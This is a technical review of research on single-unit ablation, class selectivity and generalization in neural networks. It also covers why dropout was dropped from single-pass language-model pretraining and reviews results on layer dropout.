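Cumulative ablation sets units to zero one after another in a random order, without retraining, and records the accuracy after each removal. Let a(f) be the accuracy once a fraction f of the units is gone. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. The area under it,

A = ∫₀¹ a(f) df

is the average accuracy over all fractions. With ten equally common classes, chance is 10%. A network that stays at 100% until it has lost half its units, and then falls in a straight line to 10%, has an area of 0.775. One that falls in a straight line from the start has an area of 0.55, so in this sense it relies more on single units. Morcos and colleagues averaged over several random orders, usually ten, because one unlucky order might remove an important unit early.

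Ablating a unit removes the part of the activation vector that lies along that unit's axis, so it does not directly test other directions. To test those, Morcos and colleagues added a normally distributed random number to every unit at once, which pushes the activation vector in a random direction, and gradually increased the size of the push.

The two tests differ in more than direction, because ablation destroys whatever a unit carries, while noise leaves it in place and adds an error. The noise also isn't quite neutral between directions, because Morcos and colleagues scaled it to the variance of each unit's activations. Scaling makes sense, since an error of 1 is trivial for a unit whose activations range over hundreds. But noise whose size varies between units fails the rotation test used earlier for dropout, so it still privileges the unit axes to some extent.

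### Networks that memorize their labels

Morcos and colleagues studied a fully connected classifier with two hidden layers for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. In some training runs, they shuffled a fraction of the labels among the images. Nothing in an image predicts a shuffled label, so a network can fit it only by memorizing. Memorized labels can't generalize, so they based the ablation curves on training accuracy. They removed units from every layer of the MNIST network, but only from the last three layers of the other two.

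All the networks began near 100% accuracy, and those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner as units were removed. Networks with a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always lose accuracy sooner than those with a smaller fraction. Adding noise produced the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The proposed explanation is that a list of arbitrary labels takes more information to describe than a rule, so a network that memorizes should use more of its available directions. A random disturbance is then more likely to hit a direction in use.

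Shuffled labels force a network to memorize, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst.

They then tested whether the area could replace a held-out test set. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and compared area with test accuracy. Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.914. They also repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. It had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws and was among the top five in 83%, compared with 2% and 10% for a random pick. The area also tracked overfitting, since in an MNIST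 network it began to fall when training loss and test loss diverged. Area and test loss had a correlation of −0.728 during training, although the paper's text attributes this value to an MNIST network and its caption attributes it to a CIFAR-10 network.

### Few strong directions or many weak ones

*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) partly replicated the link. It trained 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers with different batch sizes, optimizers and amounts of weight decay. The area under the random ablation curve had a correlation of −0.61 with generalization error, so networks that were more robust to ablation again tended to generalize better. This figure and the 0.914 use different kinds of correlation and different measures of performance, so the gap between them doesn't mean the replication failed.

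They also found that compressing activations predicted generalization better than removing units did. They compressed the activations for a batch of images from one class using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of activations as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Networks that kept their accuracy under strong compression generalized better, with a correlation of −0.82. Compression by principal component analysis was a weaker predictor than NMF but a stronger one than removing units. Its correlation was presumably −0.64, though the paper prints "-.064".

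Collins and colleagues also removed the main NMF or PCA directions and passed on only what was left. According to their text, the networks that had not been made to memorize were now impaired most. The heading of the accompanying figure is worded the other way round, but the rest of the caption matches the text. They present this result as evidence against the original claim that such networks are more robust to the loss of single directions.

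A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one network spreads a strong feature equally over 100 units. Removing 30 random units leaves 70% of the feature's signal, but removing the one direction that the units share leaves none. A second network stores 100 unrelated pieces of information, one per unit. Removing 30 units loses 30 pieces, but removing a single direction loses only one. Which network relies more on "single directions" therefore depends on the directions chosen. It is safest to read the finding of Morcos and colleagues as a claim about single *units* and random disturbances. A network that is barely affected by the loss of any one unit may still depend on a few combinations of units.

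### Dropout and the minimum number of copies

Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to make networks robust to ablation only up to the dropout rate. A network with enough capacity can protect a piece of information by copying it to several units, but training favors only enough copies for the information to survive the dropout masks that occur.

They tested this with fully connected networks on MNIST, at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either the true labels or completely random ones. Each hidden layer had 2,048 units, and training lasted 5,000 passes through the data. The networks with random labels took longer to train and fitted the labels less well at higher dropout rates. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that well-tuned dropout hinders the fitting of noise without harming generalization on real data.

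Every network kept nearly all its training accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached its own dropout rate. Past that point, the accuracy of the networks trained on random labels soon began to fall, and they were much more fragile than those trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust, whatever their dropout rate.

The width of the layers helps explain why protection stops near the dropout rate. In a layer of 2,048 units at p = 0.1, a mask removes about 205 units, with a standard deviation of 14. Fewer than one mask in a thousand removes more than 250 units, or about 12% of the layer, so the network is almost never trained with 20% missing. In a layer of 20 units, 13% of masks remove at least four units, or 20%, so the limit should be much less distinct there.

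However, copies alone would not produce a sharp limit. If a network holds k copies of an item on separate units, removing a random fraction f of the units destroys all k copies with probability about fᵏ.

| Copies of each item | Items lost with 10% of units removed | With 30% | With 50% | With 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 6% | 24% |

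These losses grow gradually, but accuracy can fall more steeply if a memorized label needs several items at once. If a label needs ten items, each with three copies, it survives 99% of the time when 10% of the units are removed, 76% at 30%, and 26% at 50%. With this addition, the copying argument fits the networks trained on random labels reasonably well.

A mixed code fits the ablation results at least as well as copies do. The earlier layer holding a, b and a + b can lose any one unit without harm, but losing a second leaves at most one usable combination. Large error-correcting codes similarly recover everything up to a limit and then fail abruptly. An ablation curve shows how many units a network can lose, but not whether the protection comes from copies or from a code. Morcos and colleagues didn't look for copies directly.

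The argument fits the results with true labels less well. If dropout set the number of copies, the network trained with dropout of 0.3 should have withstood more ablation than the one trained with 0.1, but it didn't. Something else must have made these networks robust. Recognizing ten digits takes little information, and the experiments of Nanda and colleagues suggest that a layer of this width would be highly redundant even without dropout. A matching network trained without dropout could settle this, but the dropout experiment didn't include one. The MNIST ablation curves without dropout come from networks with 512 units per layer and much shorter training.

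The idea that dropout provides just enough copies plausibly explains the behavior of networks that must memorize, and it correctly predicts the point at which dropout stops protecting them from ablation. For networks that learn real structure, the ablation curves don't show that dropout adds any protection.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization, unlike dropout, seemed to make networks less reliant on single units. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalization and four without, and those with it withstood ablation much better across the ablation curve. Batch normalization doesn't remove units, so it isn't obvious why it should help.

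They propose that this happens because batch normalization spreads class information more widely. A large fraction of units responded mainly to one class without batch normalization, while units trained with it were much less selective but each carried more information about the class overall. This fits Bau and colleagues' finding that batch normalization reduced the number of units that detect a recognisable concept.

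The contrast with dropout is weaker than it looks because the two experiments used different kinds of network and different datasets. The batch normalization test also used only true labels, and the networks trained with dropout on true labels were robust well past their dropout rate too. A fair comparison would train the same network with dropout, batch normalization, both, and neither, on true and on random labels.

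### Selective units and important units

To measure how strongly a unit prefers one class, Morcos and colleagues used a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

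A more selective unit isn't necessarily more informative. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for exactly one class has a selectivity of 1 and provides about 0.47 bits about the class. A unit that is equally active for five classes and silent for the rest has a selectivity of 0.38 but provides 1 bit. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this weakness and repeated their analysis with mutual information, which gave qualitatively similar results.

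They then removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. On MNIST the correlation was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Highly selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either.

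The correlation of −0.428 also pools units from all layers. Removing a unit did more damage in early layers, and selectivity rose with depth. These two trends would produce a negative correlation across the whole network even if selectivity were unrelated to the damage within each layer.

Morcos and colleagues suggest from these results that selective units may even harm a network, and that methods for explaining networks through such units may mislead. They note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as edges.

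### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet or on Places, a dataset with 365 scene classes. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A large loss in one of 365 classes barely changes the average, and small gains in other classes can hide it further.

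Cases like the bed unit were common. For over half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%. The largest drop was 50%. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

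Class selectivity still predicted overall damage poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the worst damage to any single class well. Zhou and colleagues also used a unit's selectivity to predict which class would suffer most. Their classifier, trained on units from three networks and tested on units from two others, was right 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random guess among 365 classes. A later paper, *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found a similar pattern for groups of face-selective units. Silencing them impaired recognition more for categories that activated them more strongly.

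The worst result among 365 classes might look bad whatever one removes, so Zhou and colleagues compared deleting single units with deleting random directions. They rotated a layer's units at random, deleted one coordinate in the rotated space and rotated back. Deleting random directions produced much less concentrated damage than deleting real units. This is a cleaner test than adding noise because only the axes differ between the two cases. It shows that the unit axes in these networks carry class-specific information that arbitrary directions do not.

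The researchers then trained a version of AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, randomly dropping half of its feature maps at each step. Bau and colleagues had not applied dropout to this layer in their comparison. With dropout, removing any single unit did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer units matched a recognisable concept. Single units became more important in the layer below, which had no dropout, and the researchers interpret this as compensation.

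This may be the most direct evidence of how dropout affects the units it masks in a realistic image classifier, and it counts against the idea that dropout gives units clearer meanings. Copying units would explain why no single unit is essential, but copies of concept detectors should still match concepts. The drop in matches suggests that the layer spread class information across mixed units. However, accuracy was 2% lower with the added dropout, so the network may simply have learned poorer features. The experiment also used only one dropout rate.

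The result can be reconciled with the claim that dropout doesn't discourage reliance on single units. Removing one unit from a layer of a few hundred removes a far smaller fraction than a dropout rate of 50%, and Morcos and colleagues also found that dropout protects a network when the fraction removed is below the dropout rate. Zhou and colleagues didn't test fractions above that rate. They found that batch normalization on all five convolutional layers also reduced the class information in single units, while accuracy stayed about the same as in the original network.

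### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation can show whether a finished network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation removes a unit from a network whose training assumed the unit would be there, and that copies can hide the importance of what a unit does. They therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

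loss = classification error − α · (average class selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selective units and a positive one rewards them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, penalizing selectivity (α = −1) lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Selectivity could be reduced to 0.12 before accuracy fell back to 51.6%. The penalty did not improve accuracy in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, but it could remove more than half of the network's selectivity without lowering accuracy, and nearly all of it with an accuracy loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested on Tiny ImageNet, to about 25% at α = 5.

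A network could satisfy the penalty by rotating its selective directions off the unit axes, so that no single unit is selective but some combination of units still is. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared penalized and ordinary networks using a measure that ignores rotations. Penalized networks differed more from ordinary ones than they did from each other. Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective combinations of units. These became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the upper bound on selectivity hardly changed. The penalty therefore seems to have removed selectivity from most of the network, though near the output it may only have moved selectivity into combinations of units.

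This is stronger evidence than ablation that good accuracy doesn't require class-selective units. It is consistent with the finding of Zhou and colleagues, because a network that has learned a bed unit can depend on it even if the network could have done without one had training discouraged such units.

Other results on selectivity remain hard to reconcile. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Kanda and colleagues (2020) replicated the finding that selective units don't help generalization. Amjad and colleagues (2018) also confirmed it when they removed one unit at a time, but their cumulative ablations suggested that selectivity is beneficial. Redundant units could explain the difference, since a group of selective units may matter even if each one has a substitute. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) used ablation to test whether networks rely on the highly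 selective units that linear probes rank as most important. According to the paper's subtitle, the results falsify the causal relevance of such methods.

Ukita (2018) studied selectivity for edge orientation rather than for class. Networks with more orientation-selective units generalized better, and removing those units did more damage than removing less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos reply that orientation is a far less abstract property than class. That is fair, but it narrows their conclusion. An early layer in a network that recognises beds may need edge detectors without needing bed detectors, so a low class selectivity index doesn't show that what a unit detects is unimportant.

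*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class selectivity in early and intermediate layers rises sharply in the first few epochs and then subsides. Removing selective units does much more damage during that early phase than later. This suggests that some selective units in a trained network are left over from a stage when they were useful, which would explain why removing them later has so little effect.

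### Whether reliance causes poor generalization

Ablation robustness correlates strongly with generalization, but several other factors could produce the correlation. The most obvious is the learning rate, which Morcos and colleagues varied across the 200 networks to obtain a range of generalization performance. In the sweep of 192, they varied both learning rate and batch size. Either setting could affect robustness and generalization separately.

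The 200 networks also fell into distinct clusters, with an apparent jump between high and low reliance. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the optimizer might have converged to different kinds of solution. A single difference between two groups can produce a large correlation across all the networks, but the paper reports that the correlation was also present within clusters, which partly addresses this concern.

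Another problem with the measure is that the area under a training accuracy curve depends on where the curve starts. Morcos and colleagues describe starting accuracies near 100% for all the networks they tested, but if networks at some settings in the sweep started lower, they would have had both a smaller area and a lower test accuracy simply because they had trained badly.

Training accuracy also doesn't distinguish memorized answers from learned ones. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), networks learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) from data with some false answers. Pruning one group of neurons steadily destroyed the memorized false answers while test accuracy stayed high. Pruning the neurons with periodic patterns lowered test accuracy. In the first case, an ablation curve based on training accuracy would fall even though the part of the network that generalizes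 was unharmed. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) divides neurons in a similar way, ranking them by importance and assigning the high-scoring ones to generalization and the rest to memorized noise.

Ablation curves may also depend on a network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival. Suppose each of 100 units shifts the output by the same amount. In one network, 60 units push toward the right answer and 40 push away from it, while in another the split is 90 to 10. If we remove 80 units at random, the first network is wrong about 10% of the time and tied another 12%, while the second almost never fails. The ablation curves differ greatly even though all units within each network have equally large effects. Training on arbitrary labels probably leaves a network with narrower margins, so its ablation curve may reflect the margin as much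 as the reliance on single units.

Finally, ablation can put a network into states that never occurred during training. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than fixing it at zero, so they used zero throughout. One possible reason is that many ReLU units are silent for most inputs, which makes zero the correct value most of the time. Networks trained with dropout have also been exposed to zeroed units. But PyTorch-style dropout scales up the remaining units, while ablation as Morcos and colleagues describe it does not. With 30% of the units removed, the average signal is 30% weaker than it was under dropout at p = 0.3. When ablation removes a larger fraction of units than dropout did, the network may fail partly because of this weaker signal and not only because information is missing. Rescaling the remaining units during ablation would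 separate the two effects.

A causal claim needs an experiment that changes reliance on single units and measures the effect on generalization. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with added dropout and batch normalization come close. Both changes made single units less critical to particular classes, but accuracy fell in one case and stayed about the same in the other. This is evidence against a simple rule that reducing reliance improves performance on new data. It doesn't refute the original claim, because dropout may also have lowered training accuracy, so the gap between training and test accuracy could have narrowed. The selectivity penalty did raise accuracy in one network, but it changed what units respond to, which is different from how much the network depends on them.

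### Robustness to pruning as a predictor

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a related idea on a larger scale. They removed individual weights instead of units, starting with the smallest, and recorded the smallest fraction of its weights a network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They call this fraction prunability.

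They also give a theoretical reason to expect a link. Suppose one can delete a random fraction f of a network's weights without raising its training loss by more than the allowed amount. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap between training and test error is then at most

√( [ (1 − f)‖w‖²/2 + log(N/δ) + log c ] / (2(N − 1)) )

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, N is the number of training examples and c is the number of fractions tried. For a given weight size, a larger f gives a smaller bound. But the bound covers the randomly pruned networks, not the intact one, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that for many large networks it is too loose to guarantee anything.

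Their experiment used 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different widths, depths and training settings. They measured the agreement between prunability and the generalization gap with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rank every pair of networks the same way and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Across all the networks, τ was 0.65. They also calculated τ for networks that differed in only one setting.

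| Setting that differs | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 |
| Depth | 0.23 |
| Width | 0.16 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 |

Prunability predicts generalization well when the networks differ in dropout rate, and weakly or not at all otherwise. The overall figure is therefore much weaker evidence of a general law. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing and also narrows the generalization gap, so prunability and generalization would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Almost anything else that dropout changes will also appear to predict generalization when networks differ in dropout rate. For example, a measure of weight size had a τ of −0.80 in the same networks when only the dropout rate differed, but this is poor evidence that large weights cause good generalization.

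Kuhn and colleagues also tested how much information a measure provides about the generalization gap once the training settings are known. Prunability scored 0.03 and a margin-based measure scored 0.18, where higher scores make a direct causal link to generalization more likely. They conclude that such a link seems somewhat less likely for prunability. The margin measure also predicted the gap better overall, with a τ of 0.81. These results are consistent with the possibility that ablation and pruning predict generalization partly because they reflect differences in margin.

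### What an ablation can prove

As of October 2026, the correlation has support from several sets of small image classifiers, most of them trained on CIFAR-10, but the causal claim remains unproven. *Refit the Probe* (2026) questions more generally whether ablation shows importance. Researchers often fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a layer, and then delete the probe's direction. If the network's accuracy holds, they conclude that the network doesn't need the property. The paper argues that the property usually remains in the layer after the deletion, which researchers can easily check by fitting a second probe. Ablating a single direction therefore tests whether a network is fragile to the loss of one coordinate. To test whether the network needs the property, researchers have to make the property itself unavailable.

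Testing whether a network trained with dropout needs a feature that it stores in several units requires removing those units together. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) runs a similar test on five small trained transformers, searching for attention heads and MLP blocks that carry the answer redundantly and then disabling them in groups. It found that joint removal can cause a collapse, although it reports the largest effect over two or three groups in each network rather than a typical effect.

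A version of this experiment could directly test the copying argument for dropout. Researchers would train networks on random labels at several dropout rates, group the units whose activations are nearly proportional, and remove whole groups at a time. If dropout protects the network by creating copies of units, removing a group should do far more damage than removing the same number of units at random, and the groups should be larger at higher dropout rates. If the protection comes from a mixed code, there should be few such groups.

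## How dropout left language-model pretraining

The image classifiers in the ablation studies saw the same training images many times. Language models now usually see each piece of text only once in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Most developers who publish their methods no longer use dropout at that stage. A particular model's dropout rate can still be hard to establish, because if a paper doesn't mention dropout, the rate may have been zero or the researchers may not have reported it.

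### Dropout rates from the transformer onward

The first transformer was a translation system. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) applied dropout to the embeddings and to the output of each attention and MLP block. The base model used a dropout rate of 0.1. A larger model used 0.3 for English to German, which had 4.5 million training sentence pairs, and 0.1 for English to French, which had 36 million.

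Dropout clearly helped the base model, whose perplexity on held-out German sentences rose from 4.92 to 5.77 without it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. This model had plenty of opportunity to overfit. It trained for 100,000 steps of about 25,000 source tokens each, or about 550 tokens per sentence pair. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, the model saw each pair about 22 times. By the same estimate, the larger model saw each German pair about 67 times and each French pair about eight times, which fits the lower dropout rate used for French.

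*BERT* (2018) describes a model that fills in missing words. The model was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 on all layers, making about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words of text.

Language models at first kept dropout when pretraining moved to a single pass over the data. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which treats every language task as turning one text into another. Its baseline used a dropout rate of 0.1, although pretraining never repeated any of its 34 billion tokens of data. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), an identical model scored notably better after further training on specific tasks. The paper attributes the difference to dropout in the original pretraining, but presents this as a belief rather than the result of a controlled test. Hugging Face's documentation for a revised T5, *T5 Version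 1.1*, lists turning dropout off in pretraining as a "quality win".

GPT-2's dropout rate needs a closer look because so many studies of single neurons use the model. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives the rate as 0.1, citing OpenAI's original paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). However, it also gives the original transformer's rate as 0.3, which is true of only one version of that model. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) mentions "0.1 or 0.2" for GPT-2 and the original transformer together. GPT-2 largely follows OpenAI's earlier GPT model, so it may have inherited that model's dropout settings. Some software libraries set GPT-2's dropout to 0.1 by default, but this setting applies when someone trains the model further and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained it. The rate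 was therefore probably 0.1, but these accounts are weaker evidence than a training record from OpenAI.

For later models, the table separates a documented zero from a missing report.

| Model | Dropout in pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.1 or 0.3, depending on size and language | Its paper |
| BERT | 0.1 | Its paper |
| GPT-2 | Probably 0.1 | Later accounts and library defaults |
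| T5 | 0.1 | Its paper |
| T5 Version 1.1 | Zero | Its documentation |
| GPT-3, OPT | Settings inherited from the original transformer | Elhoushi and colleagues |
| PaLM | None; dropout only in fine-tuning | Elhoushi and colleagues |
| LLaMA | Not reported | Liu and colleagues |

Liu and colleagues trained their own versions of Pythia, a family of open models built for research, at several dropout rates. These rates are easy to mistake for the one the original developers used, which Liu and colleagues don't give. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, says that most models after GPT-2 have abandoned dropout (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c*), but this general trend doesn't establish the rate for any particular current open model. The dropout rate is unknown for closed models whose developers don't publish their training settings.

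### Why a single pass changes the trade-off

Overfitting lowers the training loss only if examples are repeated. In a single pass over the data, nearly every batch contains text the model hasn't seen, so the training loss is already close to the loss on new text, and dropout has little overfitting to prevent. Raschka gives this as the reason dropout disappeared, and says it didn't really improve his own small GPT-2 replications either.

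Dropout still has drawbacks. It shrank the features in the linear networks, and more data would not have prevented this because the shrinkage followed from the exact expected loss. Dropout also slows learning because each weight gets fewer and noisier updates.

Thomas, a hobbyist, trained a model of the same size as the smallest GPT-2 on 3.26 billion tokens, once with 10% dropout and once without. Removing dropout lowered the test loss from 3.692 to 3.641, or about 5% lower perplexity, and shortened a run of more than three hours by about 15 minutes. With only one run per setting, random variation could account for part of the difference in loss. Thomas had expected dropout to help somewhat even without overfitting, by spreading knowledge across the model. The test loss doesn't measure whether dropout did spread knowledge this way.

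### Matched models with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues compared dropout rates more systematically. They trained BERT models, which predict masked words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and applied dropout in the attention and MLP blocks. The BERT models trained on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, and the Pythia models trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

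They measured each model's loss on held-out text. They also tested the Pythia models on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They fine-tuned the BERT models on SQuAD and MNLI. SQuAD consists of questions about passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

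The models without dropout had lower loss and higher BLiMP and SQuAD scores, but were only marginally better on MNLI. In a separate test of the 1.4-billion-parameter model with three random starts, a dropout rate of 0.15 harmed performance less than 0.3, but the model still learned more slowly and less steadily than without dropout.

This is good evidence that ordinary dropout hurts when a model sees its data once. But the main Pythia comparison used a rate of 0.3, well above the 0.1 used in BERT and T5, so it probably exaggerates how much developers gained by removing dropout. Dropout also hurt in the BERT comparison, which used a rate of 0.1. This doesn't show that the original BERT would have been better without dropout, because that model made 40 passes over a smaller collection of text.

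The largest model was also far smaller than current ones, and it was trained on little data for its size. The paper gives the length of the Pythia runs as 1.5 million steps in one place and about 220,000 in another. At four sequences of up to 2,048 tokens per step, the larger model was trained on at most 12 billion tokens by the first figure and 1.8 billion by the second. Those totals work out to about nine tokens per parameter and just over one, whereas Elhoushi and colleagues use 20 as the efficient number for a given amount of compute. A method that slows learning will look worst in a short run. The paper also identifies its BERT model as BERT-base in the main text but BERT-Large in the appendix.

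Liu and colleagues argue that their conclusion should extend to larger models, because overfitting grows with size and earlier work found that dropout's effects strengthen with scale. Neither point shows that dropout remains harmful in a larger model, since more overfitting would give it more to prevent. The practice of leading developers supports the conclusion only weakly, because many of them never published a comparison.

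### Editing stored facts

Liu and colleagues also tested whether dropout changes how a model stores facts. They reasoned that if dropout discourages units from depending on one another, it might lead a model to build several independent representations of the same fact. Changing the fact would then require changing all of them.

The researchers used sets of sentences that express the same relation in different words, such as "[B] is the capital of [A]" and "the capital of [A] is [B]". They shuffled the answers so that the model had to learn a false one, then tested whether the edit carried over to wordings that weren't in the editing data. Two editing methods produced different results on the BERT models.

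MEND is a gradient-based editing method. An auxiliary network takes the weight change that ordinary training on the new fact would make and converts it into one intended to leave unrelated facts unchanged. After enough pretraining, edits with MEND succeeded significantly more often in the models without dropout. ReFT leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts its activations within a small subspace, which here had four dimensions in each of four layers. ReFT showed no significant difference between the models with and without dropout.

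Liu and colleagues take the MEND result to suggest that knowledge is less scattered in models trained without dropout. This interpretation agrees with evidence from small networks that dropout can produce copies, but the MEND result supports it only indirectly, because they didn't measure where the facts were stored. They chose not to use the usual methods for locating facts, citing evidence that these methods depend heavily on the input and don't cleanly isolate stored knowledge.

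The BERT models without dropout also predicted text better, and a better model might give MEND more useful gradients however it stores its facts. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss, as Pona did for small autoencoders, would help to separate the two explanations. Even if dropout scatters the facts more, the test can't distinguish several complete copies from one code spread over many units.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ReFT is less sensitive to the distance between stored facts because it works in separate subspaces. If that is right, the lack of a difference with ReFT neither supports nor undermines their explanation.

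### Early dropout

In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023), Zhuang Liu, Xu and colleagues proposed using dropout only at the start of training. They found that early dropout helped networks that underfit their training data, and that the benefit weakened if dropout continued throughout. Dropout is usually used to reduce overfitting, which rarely occurs in language models trained for a single pass over their data, so this finding offered a possible use for dropout in those models.

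Houjun Liu, Bauer and Manning tested early dropout on Pythia by applying it for the first 35% of training and then switching it off. The resulting models were still worse than models trained without dropout. This removes the most obvious argument for keeping dropout in single-pass training, but the test used one simple schedule with an abrupt end, so it doesn't rule out every form of early dropout.

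### Dropping whole layers

Layer dropout, in which a training sequence randomly skips entire transformer layers, has recently given better results. Elhoushi and colleagues ran more than 2,400 experiments with it. Skipping a layer saves its computation, whereas ordinary dropout usually saves none in practice, because computer chips handle scattered zeros inefficiently.

At a constant rate, layer dropout made the models worse too. Skipping 10% of the layer computation raised the loss by 1.6% in a model with 271 million parameters and by 1.3% in one with 906 million. The best results came from skipping later layers more often and reducing the rate to zero over the course of training. For layer ℓ of L layers and step t of T steps, both counted from zero, the rate was

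p = p_max · ℓ/(L − 1) · (1 − t/(T − 1))

Averaging over layers halves p_max, and averaging over steps halves it again, so this schedule saves a fraction p_max/4 of the layer computation, or 20% when p_max is 0.8. The table gives the results for the largest models, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Maximum rate | Computation saved | Loss without / with layer dropout | Loss when every other layer is skipped, without / with |
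|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 15% | 1.849 / 1.836 | 4.260 / 2.282 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 20% | 1.732 / 1.745 | 6.446 / 2.129 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.99 | 25% | No comparison / 1.663 | No comparison / 1.991 |

Layer dropout slightly lowered the loss of the 1.8-billion-parameter model and slightly raised the loss of the 3.9-billion-parameter model. The abstract of the conference version of *Don't Drop Dropout* reports a lower loss for the 3.9-billion-parameter model at 20% savings, which conflicts with the longer version's figures. The largest model had no matching run without dropout, so the effect of layer dropout on its loss at 25% savings is unknown.

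There is good evidence, up to 3.9 billion parameters, that layer dropout can save computation with little increase in loss. With the recommended schedule, smaller models also stayed within about 0.5% of the ordinary loss when trained on much more data per parameter. The evidence that layer dropout improves models is weaker, and depends on whether one compares them after the same number of steps or the same amount of computation. Comparing at equal computation favours layer dropout, because a model that skips layers can take more steps.

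The last column of the table shows that, as in the ablation studies, networks tolerated losing the kind of part that dropout had removed during training. Models trained on the decreasing schedule finished training without dropout, yet they also withstood the removal of their final layers much better than ordinary models did. Early exposure to dropout therefore had a lasting effect on how the layers worked together. But layer dropout does not single out neurons or any other feature axis, so adopting this recipe would not bring back the kind of dropout that privileges units. Elhoushi and colleagues leave open whether masking neurons would give similar robustness.

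### Repeated data and fine-tuning

The argument against dropout depends on having fresh training data. Elhoushi and colleagues cite Xue and colleagues (2023), who found that dropout still helped language models that saw their data several times or had little of it. They also point to ConvNeXt image classifiers, which needed much less layer dropout when trained on more images. The translation results of Vaswani and colleagues fit the same pattern. A developer who repeats text because new text is scarce may therefore have reason to use dropout again, although the best rate would probably depend on the number of repetitions and the size of the model.

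Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task, usually takes more than one pass over a small dataset. Researchers have long used dropout for it. Hinton and colleagues fine-tuned a network for recognising handwritten digits that had been pretrained layer by layer. Dropout reduced its errors from about 118 with ordinary fine-tuning to about 92. In a second type of pretrained network, dropout reduced errors from about 94 to 79.

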